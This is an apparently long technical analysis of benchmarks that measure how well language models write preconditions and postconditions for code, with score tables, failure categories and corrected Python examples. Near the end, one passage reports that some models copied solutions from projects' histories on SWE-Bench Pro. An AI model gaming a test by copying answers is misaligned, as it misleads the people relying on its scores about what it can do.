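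Claude's 82.0% seems hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that about 65% of its failures came from the connecting code. Claude failed 399 issues, so if each counts once in the classification, the connecting code was at fault in about 260. Yet only 90 of Claude's wrappers could not be installed and run. Many of the files probably broke after the wrapper had started, because an undefined name causes no error until a condition uses it, and a missing parameter causes none until a test supplies that argument. So 82.0% overstates how many of Claude's files were in working order.

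### Supplying a working scaffold

To find out how much the connecting code hinders models, Chen and colleagues created an easier version of the task. They took generated files that had passed both the correctness and completeness tests and replaced the bodies of the precondition and postcondition with placeholders. The remaining scaffold contained the imports, the wrapper, the code that installs it and the signatures of the two conditions. The model only had to fill in the conditions.

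Passing files existed for 200 issues. Chen and colleagues dropped two because their scaffolds still contained extra helper functions, which left 198. They then compared each model's results with its original results on the same issues:

| Model | Whole file | Conditions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 24.2% | 59.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.5% | 62.6% |

The other two models also improved, GPT-5-mini from 48 passes to 118 and Claude from 100 to 124. The gap between them shrank from 26 percentage points to 3, which suggests that much of Claude's lead came from writing better connecting code.

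Luck in the original run can explain only a small part of GPT-5-mini's gain. In five later runs on all 500 issues without a scaffold, it passed between 10.6% and 15.8%, compared with 9.6% originally. The best of those runs passed 79 issues. Even if all 79 had been among these 198 issues, the pass rate on them would have been 40%, far below 59.6%.

The selection of issues makes the results harder to generalise. The experiment included only issues for which some model had already written a passing specification. For each of these issues, therefore, a wrapper can reach the target function and conditions that satisfy the tests exist. Both may be false for the other 300 issues, where a scaffold might help much less. The selection also favours Claude in the comparison without scaffolds. About half of the issues were included because Claude had already succeeded on them, so its 50.5% was largely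 fixed in advance and is weak evidence of how it would do on a new issue.

The results still give a lower bound for the whole benchmark. If scaffolds helped GPT-5-mini with none of the remaining issues, its 118 passes would be 23.6% of all 500 issues, which is more than Claude achieved without scaffolds.

The scaffolds may also reveal part of the answer. For example, a scaffold taken from the `as_set` file would still import `ConditionSet`, the type of result that the reporter expected. It would also pass the error to the postcondition, which hints that the error matters. Some of the improvement would then come from these hints, so a scaffold written without knowledge of a passing answer would help less.

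Even with these advantages, Claude failed on 74 of the 198 issues. These issues were all known to be solvable, and Claude had a working wrapper for each, so most of the remaining errors must be in the conditions it wrote.

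## Checking conditions against the buggy and the fixed code

A wrapper can run without errors and still contain useless conditions. Researchers therefore test whether the conditions accept correct code and reject buggy code when it runs. The scores depend heavily on the tests and on whether a single mistake counts as total failure.

### Scores for a single function

Endres and colleagues define the basic measures for a function with a written description, a reference solution `r` and a set of test inputs `T`. A truly correct postcondition would hold for every legal input. Showing this would take a formal proof, so they check only the inputs in `T`:

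```
post is test-set correct  if  post(i, r(i)) is true for every i in T
```

Here `r(i)` is the reference solution's output for input `i`.

A model may get a postcondition right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The measure accept@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has written m postconditions for a problem and c of them are correct, then

```
accept@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
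```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 correct postconditions out of 10, accept@1 is 30% and accept@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Averaged over the 164 Python problems, GPT-4's accept@k for whole-behaviour postconditions rose from 0.63 for one attempt to 0.88 for ten. The much weaker StarChat's score rose from 0.21 to 0.82, nearly matching GPT-4's at ten attempts.

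Correctness alone is not enough, since a postcondition that is always true satisfies every test. The second measure is therefore the share of mutants that a correct postcondition catches. For a set of mutants `CM`:

```
                 number of mutants c in CM for which
                 post(i, c(i)) is false for some i in T
share caught  =  --------------------------------------
                 number of mutants in CM
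```

The `remove_duplicates` postcondition can serve as an example. It requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every such number to be in the result. For the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, four possible mutants give these results:

| Mutant | Output | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one copy of each number | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | Yes |
| Returns the input unchanged | `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` | Yes |
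| Returns an empty list | `[]` | Yes |
| Returns the right numbers in reverse | `[4, 3, 1]` | No |

The postcondition catches three of the four mutants, a score of 0.75. With only the first three it would have scored 1, so the score depends on who made the mutants and how. Endres and colleagues found that deliberate errors were easier to catch, as GPT-4's single-aspect postconditions caught 52% of all mutants but only 40% of those that arose when GPT-3.5 was trying to solve the problem.

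The number of tests also affects how many incorrect postconditions are counted as correct. A manual check of 900 postconditions found that only 1.1% had been wrongly counted as correct, all on one problem and all because of negative inputs. With the problems' original, smaller test sets, 7% of GPT-4's accept@10 successes would have been false.

### Scores for two versions of a project

In CodeSpecBench, the fixed version of the project takes the place of the reference solution, and the buggy version takes the place of the mutants. Chen and colleagues judge a specification by three rules:

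```
correct:      accepts every trigger and regression test on the fixed version
complete:     rejects every trigger test on the buggy version
strict pass:  both correct and complete
```

The rules apply to whole tests rather than to single inputs and outputs. A test may call the target function hundreds of times or never. If it never calls the function, the conditions are not checked, and the test counts in the specification's favour on the fixed version. Many of the regression tests may never call the function, because they cover other parts of the project.

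Suppose an issue has 120 regression tests and 3 trigger tests, which is close to the average. A specification rejects all three trigger tests on the buggy version. On the fixed version, it accepts 122 of the 123 tests but rejects one regression test that calls the function with a tuple, because the precondition allows only lists. This one false alarm makes the specification incorrect, so it does not pass and gets the same strict score as a file that Python could not load.

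Small error rates add up over many tests. A specification with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each test would accept all 123 tests only 29% of the time. The actual chance is probably higher, because tests often call a function in similar ways and false alarms tend to occur together.

Chen and colleagues also publish a fractional score, which gives credit for partial success. They compute the share of valid tests that each specification accepts and the share of invalid tests that it rejects, and average both over the 500 issues. They then combine the two averages, C and K, with a harmonic mean:

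```
fractional score = 2 / (1/C + 1/K) = 2CK / (C + K)
```

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's specifications accepted 67.9% of the valid tests and rejected 57.9% of the invalid ones:

```
2 × 67.9 × 57.9 / (67.9 + 57.9) = 62.5
```

A harmonic mean is low when either value is low. Conditions that accept everything have C = 100 and K = 0, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 0.

Claude's 62.5 is calculated from two averages across the issues, so it does not mean that 62.5% of its specifications were usable. A model whose specifications accepted everything on half of the issues and rejected everything on the other half would get 50% on both averages and a fractional score of 50%, although none of its specifications could tell the buggy version from the fixed one. On the programming puzzles in the other half of the benchmark, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the harmonic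 mean for each puzzle before they average.

### How crashes count

A condition can crash instead of evaluating to true or false, for example by reading an attribute of `None`. In POSTCONDBENCH, Zhang and Zhai give each run of a function with its conditions a value of 1 if all tests pass and all conditions hold, 0 if a condition is violated, and −1 if the run fails for any other reason. Only a 1 counts as accepting the correct code, and only a 0 counts as catching a mutant, so a crash counts as neither. In a sample of 50 cases in which correct conditions missed a mutant, 6% were crashes of this kind.

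The question is harder to answer for CodeSpecBench because the trigger tests fail on the buggy version even without conditions. If every failed test counted as a rejection, an empty specification would be complete. Chen and colleagues evidently do not count this way. One specification, written for the web library Requests, checks almost nothing, and they classify it as correct but not complete.

The paper gives no explicit rule for whether a crash counts as rejecting the buggy version, but its results suggest that crashes at startup do not count and later ones do. None of the files by Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, ever ran, and its completeness is 0%. On 185 issues, Claude's specifications rejected the buggy version but also failed on the fixed one. Faulty conditions made up only 34.7% of Claude's classified failures, or about 138 of its 399 failed issues if each issue counts once. The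 other 47 or more of the 185 must then have been due to broken connecting code, such as a missing import, which would make tests fail on both versions.

Completeness on the repository issues is therefore probably somewhat too high. The strict pass rate should be largely unaffected, because code that crashes on both versions fails the correctness test.

### Results on the 500 issues

The five best models scored as follows. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

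| Model | Correct | Complete | Strict pass | Fractional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% (16.8–23.8) | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% (14.8–21.6) | 55.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% (7.2–12.2) | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% (6.2–11.2) | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.2% | 30.2% | 6.8% (4.8–9.0) | 35.4 |

All five are models from 2025. The other ten models all passed fewer than 4% of the issues.

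These percentages also determine how many issues fall into each combination of outcomes:

| Outcome | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the fix and rejects the bug | 101 | 91 | 43 |
| Accepts the fix but misses the bug | 86 | 63 | 51 |
| Rejects the bug but fails on the fix | 185 | 174 | 250 |
| Misses the bug and fails on the fix | 128 | 172 | 156 |

GPT-5's specifications rejected the buggy code on 293 issues, more than any other model's, but on 250 of these the specification also failed on the repaired code. When a GPT-5 specification rejected the buggy code, it therefore accepted the repaired code about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for Claude.

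Chen and colleagues computed the confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing 500 issues at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score from the same stored answers, so the intervals do not reflect how much a model's answers vary between runs. GPT-5-mini's best repeat run scored 15.8%, well above the top of the model's interval. Claude's two-point lead over Gemini and GPT-5-mini's one-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. The gap between these two pairs is more convincing.

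Memorised repairs do not seem to explain the top scores. GPT-5-mini had located the repairs for 34 issues without seeing the code, and Claude did no better on those issues (17.6%) than on the rest (20.4%). However, Claude may have memorised repairs for different issues than GPT-5-mini did.

A specification could also pass without usefully describing the bug, so Chen and colleagues read a random sample of 50 of Claude's 101 passing specifications. They judged 44 to be meaningful, 6 weak and none trivial. The weak ones concerned the issue but checked only something shallow or indirect, such as the absence of an error. If the rest are similar, Claude wrote a meaningful passing specification for about 89 issues, or 18% of the benchmark.

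One of the meaningful postconditions checks the distance between two SymPy points that have different numbers of coordinates. It adds zeros to the shorter point and recalculates the distance. For the points (0, 0) and (3, 0, 4), the correct distance is 5, so a function that ignored the third coordinate would return 3 and fail.

As expected, the audit found no trivial specifications. A condition that is always true cannot reject the buggy version, so it cannot pass the strict test. The weak specifications are more worrying because they passed that test, and only a human reader noticed they were weak.

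### Too loose on puzzles, too strict on projects

Models seem to write specifications that are too loose in the puzzle half of CodeSpecBench and too strict in the half with repository issues, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret the results. Far more of the puzzle specifications are correct than complete, while on the repository issues more are complete than correct.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) supports the finding about looseness. It reports that the assertions current models write when prompted are often invalid, trivial or too weak to reject faulty code.

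The contrast becomes much weaker, however, when one looks at the share of cases that each specification got right:

| Task and model | Correct | Complete | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0% | 46.0% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Puzzles, GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
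| Issues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.4% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Issues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Issues, GPT-5 | 18.8% | 58.6% | 52.0% | 59.4% |

(For the puzzles, the first two columns cover the original 2,494, and the last two cover the 2,347 that remained after Chen and colleagues removed those with more than one valid answer. This changed no model's pass rate by more than 1.7 points.)

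On the puzzles, Gemini's specifications were slightly better at rejecting invalid cases than at accepting valid ones, and the gap was larger for GPT-5's. On the issues, Claude's and Gemini's specifications were better at accepting valid cases than at rejecting invalid ones.

Much of the apparent contrast comes from the number of cases. Each original puzzle has about 68 wrong outputs, plus invalid inputs, and a specification that accepts any of them is incomplete. An issue has only about three trigger tests for the buggy version, but more than 120 tests on which a false alarm makes the specification incorrect. For Claude on the repository issues, strict and fractional completeness are almost the same, at 57.2% and 57.9%, while strict and fractional correctness are 30 points apart. Claude's incorrect specifications still accepted nearly half of the valid tests on average.

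The tasks also differ in ways that make these mistakes more likely. A puzzle normally states which inputs are allowed and what the function must return, so valid cases rarely contain anything unexpected. Its wrong outputs come from other models' failed solutions, and some are nearly right, so a condition must cover every exception in the puzzle to reject them all. In a project, the issue describes one failure, but code throughout the codebase may call the function in ways the prompt doesn't mention. A model that guesses the allowed types from a few files can easily forbid one that the project uses. Errors in the connecting code also make valid tests fail, which makes the conditions look stricter than they are.

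A loose condition that rejects 95% of wrong outputs can still miss the bug a developer needs to catch, because the faulty program may produce one of the other 5%.

### Comparison with writing patches

The same models are better at repairing the code than at specifying it. Chen and colleagues asked several of them to write one patch per issue without using any tools, and ran the patches against the trigger and regression tests:

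| Model | Specifications: strict pass | Patches: issues resolved | Specifications: fractional score | Patches: average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.2% | 45.8% | 62.5 | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 21.8% | 55.9 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 | 8.6% | 19.2% | 55.5 | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.4% | 8.7 | 8.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that specifications are significantly harder to write than solutions. They also compare Claude's conditions with the 77.2% patch score that Anthropic published. That comparison is less fair because companies usually get such scores with agents that can search the project and run its tests, while Claude wrote its conditions in one attempt.

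Even in the fairer comparison, a specification has to meet a stricter standard than a patch. A patch has to pass the trigger and regression tests on one version of the project, while a specification has to accept the same tests on the fixed version and also reject the trigger tests on the buggy one. A patch can also differ from the developers' repair in ways the tests do not check, but a specification has to fit that repair, which the model has never seen, on every call the tests make. If the developers' repair returns a tuple and the model's postcondition requires a list, the postcondition fails.

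However, conditions can pass without solving the problem. The `as_set` postcondition specified almost nothing except the answer to one equation, whereas a patch has to contain a working change to the code.

Formatting probably lowered both sets of scores. For conditions, the connecting code failed most often. For patches, the model had to write a unified diff, which lists the changed lines with their surroundings. A small mistake in the diff can make the patch impossible to apply, and Gemini's results suggest that this happened often. A patch that applied but changed nothing would still pass all the regression tests, which make up about 97% of the tests on an average issue. Yet Gemini's patches passed only 31.1% of the tests on average, so well over half of them probably never applied or ran. Gemini may therefore be much better at repairs than its 21.8% suggests, and the near tie with its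 18.2% for specifications means little.

The gap is even larger on the puzzles, which involve neither wrappers nor diffs. Claude solved 91.3% of them but wrote passing specifications for 41.8%, and GPT-5 solved 88.2% but wrote passing specifications for 41.6%. This is surprising because a model that can solve a puzzle could put its solution inside the postcondition and compare the results.

Part of the explanation is that the puzzles also require more of specifications than of solutions. A specification needs a precondition that rejects invalid inputs, while the solutions are tested only on valid ones. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, about half of the failed test cases involved types or ranges, which they attribute to wrongly described inputs. The results support the claim that models often fail to write a full specification for code they can write correctly,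 but they don't show how much of this is due to a lack of understanding.

### POSTCONDBENCH and its mutants

One real bug is a limited test of a specification. On the repository issues, "complete" means only that the conditions caught the reported bug, and they may still allow many other bugs. Zhang and Zhai chose mutants for POSTCONDBENCH because a real repair usually comes with just one buggy version.

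The 420 functions, half in Python and half in Java, were selected from 941 projects that could be set up automatically, out of 10,000 popular projects on GitHub. Each function has a comment of more than 15 words, is reasonably long or complex, and has tests that run at least 90% of its lines. On average, the tests run about 99% of a function's lines.

Fixed rules produce some of the mutants by making small changes, such as replacing a returned value with `None`, and GPT-4o-mini produces the rest by rewriting single lines to introduce a defect. Zhang and Zhai kept mutants that failed the project's tests without crashing, about 24 per function. To make sure the task was possible, they had GPT-5-mini draft a set of postconditions for each function that would accept the original code and reject every mutant. Two experts completed the sets where the model failed. These reference sets are not used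 in scoring.

A generated set is correct if it accepts the original function on all tests, and it counts as complete only if it is correct and also rejects every mutant. Zhang and Zhai's "complete" is therefore comparable to a strict pass in CodeSpecBench. Averaged over both languages and over prompts with code, comments or both, the models scored:

| Model | Correct | Correct and rejects every mutant | At least one such set in five attempts |
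|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 20.7% | 29.2% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 6.4% |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5, but only a third of its correct sets rejected every mutant, compared with just over half of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also improved much more with extra attempts.

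Claude's 20.7% on POSTCONDBENCH is almost the same as its 20.2% on the repository issues, but this is a coincidence because the tasks differ. The POSTCONDBENCH models did not have to write a wrapper or preconditions, and they had a detailed comment or working code to go by, but their conditions had to reject about 24 faulty programs instead of one.

Functions that depend on the rest of their project are harder to specify. Zhang and Zhai compared them with standalone functions, which need only the language's built-in types and standard library. Across the five models, the share of condition sets that were correct and rejected every mutant was 9.0% for standalone Python functions and 3.5% for dependent ones. In Java it was 31.6% and 18.8%. The share that were correct fell proportionally less, from 23.9% to 18.1% in Python (about a quarter) and from 48.8% to 41.0% in Java (about a sixth). A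 model that doesn't know how the project's types behave can still write a correct condition, but it will struggle to write one strong enough to reject the mutants.

Longer functions are harder too. When Claude was given only the code, 38.8% of its sets were complete for functions under 20 lines, compared with 7.6% for functions of 40 lines or more. Dependent functions may tend to be longer, so the two effects could overlap. Both difficulties probably apply to functions in bug reports, which come from large projects and often depend on many other files.

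The scores depend more on the kind of mutant than on the number. Removing a random fifth of the mutants hardly changed the scores, but removing all the model-written mutants raised Claude's share of complete sets from 20.7% to 29.4%. Many conditions that caught the simple changes missed the less predictable ones. Other kinds of mutant might lower the scores further.

### Weaknesses in the tests

The tests can be too weak and accept wrong behaviour, or too narrow and reject correct behaviour. SWE-bench Verified has both problems.

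CodeSpecBench makes up for weak tests by adding tests from an earlier project, UTBoost. But *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that UTBoost strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 issues, while its own method strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the issues. In this method, a model writes tests for parts of the repair that the existing tests never run, then writes plausible but wrong patches and tests that expose them. Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them, about one in five, failed the new ones. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

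Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, took a similar approach. They altered the developers' repairs and found that for 77% of the issues, at least one altered repair still passed every test. They managed to write useful new tests for 211 issues, and these tests lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

These weaknesses affect patches and conditions differently. A wrong patch can pass because no test reveals its mistake, so the patch scores in the comparison above are probably too high. Generated conditions run on the developers' repaired code, which presumably behaves as intended, but the tests can't expose a condition that wrongly forbids a kind of call they never make.

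Yu and colleagues describe a Django issue whose fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program, which requires text. The original tests use only text passwords, so 25 wrong patches without the conversion passed. A precondition requiring a text password would also pass these tests, although the fixed function accepts other types.

Conditions can also miss behaviour outside the function they are attached to. In another Django issue, the fix changed how the function `escape` formats special characters. Another function, `urlize`, relied on the old format, so the developers updated it as well. Li and colleagues describe an agent's patch that changed only `escape` and passed the tests, because none of them checked the two functions together. A postcondition on `escape` alone would also accept this patch, however precisely it described the new format.

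Tests can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of about 138 issues that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these issues had tests that rejected working solutions. The auditors deliberately chose hard issues, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower, but it would still be about one in six even if all the other issues had sound tests.

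The repaired code passes the trigger tests by definition, so they do not directly cause false alarms for a good condition, but they can make completeness unfairly hard to reach. If a trigger test checks a detail that the issue never mentions, a condition based on the issue will probably not reject the buggy code in that test. Because a complete specification must reject the buggy code in every trigger test, it then fails for omitting a detail that was not in the model's input.

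Weak tests therefore make the strict pass rate too high, and narrow tests make it too low. Nobody has measured the two effects for conditions, so it isn't clear which is larger.

### Newer models and agents

The scores above are probably well below what current models could achieve. The December 2026 revision of CodeSpecBench still covers only models released in 2025 or earlier. No CodeSpecBench scores appear to have been published for models released in 2026, or for agents that can run and correct their conditions before submitting them.

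Models have quickly become better at writing patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection of 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Those scores come from agents writing patches, so they do not imply that models have improved as much at writing conditions. But many of the failures in CodeSpecBench were missing imports and similar errors, which an agent could find by running its file once.

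The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro after finding about 30% of its tasks flawed, so it is not an obvious replacement for measuring conditions. The article adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. If a project's history contained the repair, an agent writing conditions could likewise read it and describe the repaired function. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it had understood the issue.

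## Conditions that reject correct code

A generated file can run as intended and still fail on the repaired code because its conditions forbid something the project rightly allows. Chen and colleagues sort such conditions into three groups. An over-restrictive condition is stricter than valid behaviour requires. A representation-dependent condition works for only one of the data forms a function accepts or returns. An abstraction-violating condition tests internal details instead of behaviour a caller can observe.

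| Type of condition | Share of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's classified failures | Share of DeepSeek-V3.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Over-restrictive | 18.7% | 12.7% |
| Representation-dependent | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Abstraction-violating | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Total | 34.7% | 23.8% |

DeepSeek's smaller total doesn't mean that it writes better conditions, because more of its files failed from syntax errors and other faults in the connecting code before any condition could raise a false alarm. Over-restrictive conditions account for almost the same share of the failures caused by conditions in both models, 54% for Claude and 53% for DeepSeek. The classification has no group for conditions that are too weak, so it can't show whether false alarms are more common than missed bugs.

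### Over-restrictive: a type check in Astropy

Astropy, a library for astronomers, has a class named `Quantity` for numbers with units, such as 3 metres. The class works with the array library NumPy. When an argument has a method named `__array_ufunc__`, NumPy calls that method instead of running its own code for functions such as `np.add`. According to NumPy's *A Mechanism for Overriding Ufuncs*, if several arguments have this method, NumPy tries them in turn and uses the first result other than `NotImplemented`, so a method can return `NotImplemented` to leave the operation to the next argument's method.

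Astropy issue 13977 is about returning `NotImplemented` when `Quantity` can't handle another argument. Claude's postcondition covered part of this behaviour. It also contained a line about functions that return several results at once, which checked each result `r`:

```python
assert isinstance(r, (Quantity, np.ndarray, type(None)))
```

The assertion required every result to be a `Quantity`, an array or `None`. NumPy's `frexp` function splits a number into a fraction and a power of two. For 4 it returns 0.5 and 3, because 4 = 0.5 × 2³. These are plain numbers, so the assertion fails even though the answer is right.

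In a test run, this error shows up as an `AssertionError` in a test that uses `frexp`, a function unrelated to the issue. A developer who looked only at the list of failed tests might conclude that the repair had broken `frexp`.

Widening the check removes this false alarm:

```python
assert r is None or isinstance(r, (Quantity, np.ndarray)) or np.isscalar(r)
```

The new line still relies on a guess that no other type of result exists. Deleting the line would be safer, because the issue is not about the types of valid results. A condition based on the issue would apply only to calls with an argument that `Quantity` can't handle, and would require them to return `NotImplemented`.

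### Representation-dependent: sparse matrices and trees

Many machine-learning functions take a table `X`, with one row per example, and a list `y`, with one label per example. One generated specification contained this check:

```python
assert len(X) == len(y), "X and y must have same length"
```

The requirement is right, since each row needs a label. But `X` may be a sparse matrix, which saves memory by storing only the entries that aren't zero, and Python's `len` doesn't work on sparse matrices. The test run then shows a `TypeError` from inside the condition, because the condition crashes before it can compare anything. The following version works for lists, ordinary arrays and sparse matrices:

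```python
def rows(data):
    return data.shape[0] if hasattr(data, "shape") else len(data)

assert rows(X) == rows(y)
```

In another case, from the puzzle half of CodeSpecBench, a generated postcondition rejected every correct output because it expected the wrong type. The task is to build a binary tree from a list of numbers. The largest number goes at the top, and the numbers to its left and right in the list form the two branches by the same rule, so `[1, 3, 2]` gives a tree with 3 at the top, 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The postcondition required the output to be a list of the tree's values, level by level, such as `[3, 1, 2]`, but the benchmark passed it a `TreeNode` object.

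The specification still counted as complete, because it rejected all the wrong trees as well. This is no achievement if the wrong trees also arrived as `TreeNode` objects, since the type check would have rejected them without looking at the numbers. A better condition follows the branches:

```python
def check(node, numbers):
    if not numbers:
        assert node is None
        return
    largest = max(numbers)
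    i = numbers.index(largest)
    assert node is not None and node.val == largest
    check(node.left, numbers[:i])
    check(node.right, numbers[i + 1:])
```

To write this, a model has to know that the output is a node with the fields `val`, `left` and `right`. Chen and colleagues included starter code, which normally shows these details, when they asked models to solve a puzzle, but their prompt for specifications contained only the description. The model may therefore have understood the tree but guessed wrongly how the code represents it.

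### Abstraction-violating: a private field in Matplotlib

The example that Chen and colleagues give of this error uses names from Matplotlib:

```python
assert not self._frameon or self.patch.get_visible() == False
```

`patch` is the shape that fills a plot's background, and `_frameon` records whether Matplotlib should draw the frame and background. The line requires at least one of them to be off, presumably to check that the background doesn't appear. The underscore in `_frameon` marks the name as internal by Python convention, so other code shouldn't rely on it.

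A repair could instead hide the background by making it transparent. The user would see the same plot, but the condition would fail with an `AssertionError`. If the repair renamed the private field, the condition would crash with an `AttributeError`.

To accept any way of hiding the background, a condition can examine the finished picture:

```python
figure.set_facecolor("magenta")
figure.canvas.draw()
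pixels = np.asarray(figure.canvas.buffer_rgba())
assert tuple(pixels[row, column, :3]) == (255, 0, 255)
```

This code colours the area behind the plot magenta, draws the figure, and checks that the magenta shows through at `row` and `column`, an empty spot inside the plot. It is slower than reading the private field, and it has to restore the old colour afterwards. If the wrapped function were the one that draws the figure, the postcondition would call it again and never finish. Reading the private field is much easier and sometimes may be the only practical option.

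This problem is much older than language models. David Parnas argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that each part of a program should hide a design decision from the others, so that programmers can change the decision later without rewriting everything else. A condition that reads `_frameon` breaks this rule. Cliff Jones applied a similar idea to specifications in *Systematic Software Development Using VDM* (1986). A specification has what he called implementation bias if it distinguishes between internal states that no sequence of the available operations could tell apart.

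Whether the Matplotlib condition is biased under Jones's test depends on whether one counts only what the user sees or also what other code can read. A hidden background and a transparent one look the same, but a program could tell them apart by calling the public method `get_visible()`.

CodeSpecBench probably understates how common this error is, because it tests each specification on only one correct version of the project, the developers' own repair. A condition that relies on internal details passes this test if the repair has the same details, but it could still reject a different and equally good patch.

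### Where the groups overlap

The definition of an over-restrictive condition also covers the other two groups. Chen and colleagues describe the tree postcondition as representation-dependent and also say it makes an over-restrictive assumption. The Astropy check could also count as representation-dependent, since it rejects 0.5 for being a plain number rather than for its value. The totals of 34.7% and 23.8% are therefore more reliable than the split between the groups.

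Whether the requirement is sound matters more to someone repairing a condition. The requirement in the sparse-matrix case is sound, and only the way of measuring has to change. In the Astropy case, nothing in the issue supports the requirement, so rewriting it more carefully achieves little.

### Mistakes in the logic of a check

Some false alarms have a simpler cause, which is that the model made a mistake in the code of the condition. One puzzle asks for a function that replaces every full stop in an internet address with `[.]`. GPT-5 solved it correctly, but also wrote a postcondition that, leaving out a type check, amounts to this:

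```python
def postcondition(address, result):
    assert result == address.replace(".", "[.]")
    assert "." not in result
```

For `203.0.113.0`, the correct answer is `203[.]0[.]113[.]0`. It satisfies the first assertion but not the second, because `[.]` contains a full stop. Every valid address has full stops, so the postcondition rejects every correct answer. Testing it on a single example would have exposed the mistake. Deleting the last line fixes the postcondition. If a postcondition already requires the result to equal the correct answer, any further assertion about the result is redundant or wrong.

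The case also helps explain why models that can solve a puzzle often fail to specify it. GPT-5 put the solution inside the postcondition, but then made the postcondition incorrect by adding another check.

In scikit-learn issue 11578, the error is harder to spot. Logistic regression, a method for sorting data into classes, can handle more than two classes in different ways, and the setting `multi_class` selects one. The issue requires the function `_log_reg_scoring_path` to pass this setting to a model it creates internally. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct patch. In a separate run, it wrote a specification that looked for the key `"multi_class"` in the recorded setting, as if it were a dictionary, but the recorded value was the string `"multinomial"`. Python's `in` operator looks for a key in a dictionary but for a piece of text in a string, so the check raised no type error and evaluated to false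 because "multinomial" does not contain "multi_class".

A test run reports this as a failed assertion, exactly as it would report a real violation. The condition should have compared the setting that the internal model received with the one that the caller requested:

```python
assert actual_multi == multi_class
```

Qwen3-32B's precondition for Django issue 14089 demanded that the bug be present, in other words that `reversed()` still fail on an `OrderedSet`. In shortened form, it was:

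```python
def precondition():
    try:
        reversed(OrderedSet([1, 2, 3]))
    except TypeError:
        return
    assert False
```

The error message reads "Expected TypeError before applying the patch", which suggests that the model confused the state before the repair with the state before the call. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the returned sequence with the expected order:

```python
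assert list(reversed(OrderedSet([1, 2, 3]))) == [3, 2, 1]
```

This line passes on the repaired code. On the buggy code, `reversed()` raises the `TypeError` that the issue is about.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Zhang and Zhai use the term "semantic overreach" for conditions that require behaviour that neither the comment nor the code supports. They attribute 17 of 50 faulty conditions (34%) to it, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. These conditions were written from comments and code, so the share may be different for conditions written from issue reports.

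One example concerns a function that tidies up names. Its comment explains that it removes repeating and trailing underscores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which saw the comment but not the function's code, wrote a condition that the result must not *start* with an underscore. A condition that follows the comment would be:

```python
assert not result.endswith("_")
assert "__" not in result
```

In the other example, Claude saw the code as well. A Java method reads a given number of bits and returns them as a `long`, Java's 64-bit whole number. According to its comment, the method "doesn't handle signed values", so Claude required the result to be zero or more. Zhang and Zhai take the comment to mean only that the method gives the sign no special treatment. A `long` is negative when its first bit is 1, so the method returns a negative number if it reads 64 bits that begin with 1. A human programmer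 might well have misread this comment too. The best repair is to delete the condition, because the comment doesn't specify a range.

Issue reports probably make overly strict conditions more likely than comments do. Bruno and colleagues found that a third of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified don't state the expected behaviour, and reports that nobody has screened for clarity probably omit it more often.

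### Postconditions without preconditions

A postcondition can also raise a false alarm because nothing limits the inputs to which it applies. *Beyond Postconditions* studies this problem with a task named NL2Contract, in which a model writes a precondition and a postcondition together. One function in the study returns the largest prime factor of a number `n`, on the assumption that `n` is greater than 1 and not itself prime. A model that had to write only a postcondition produced, in slightly simplified form:

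```python
assert n % result == 0
assert all(result % i != 0 for i in range(2, int(result**0.5) + 1))
```

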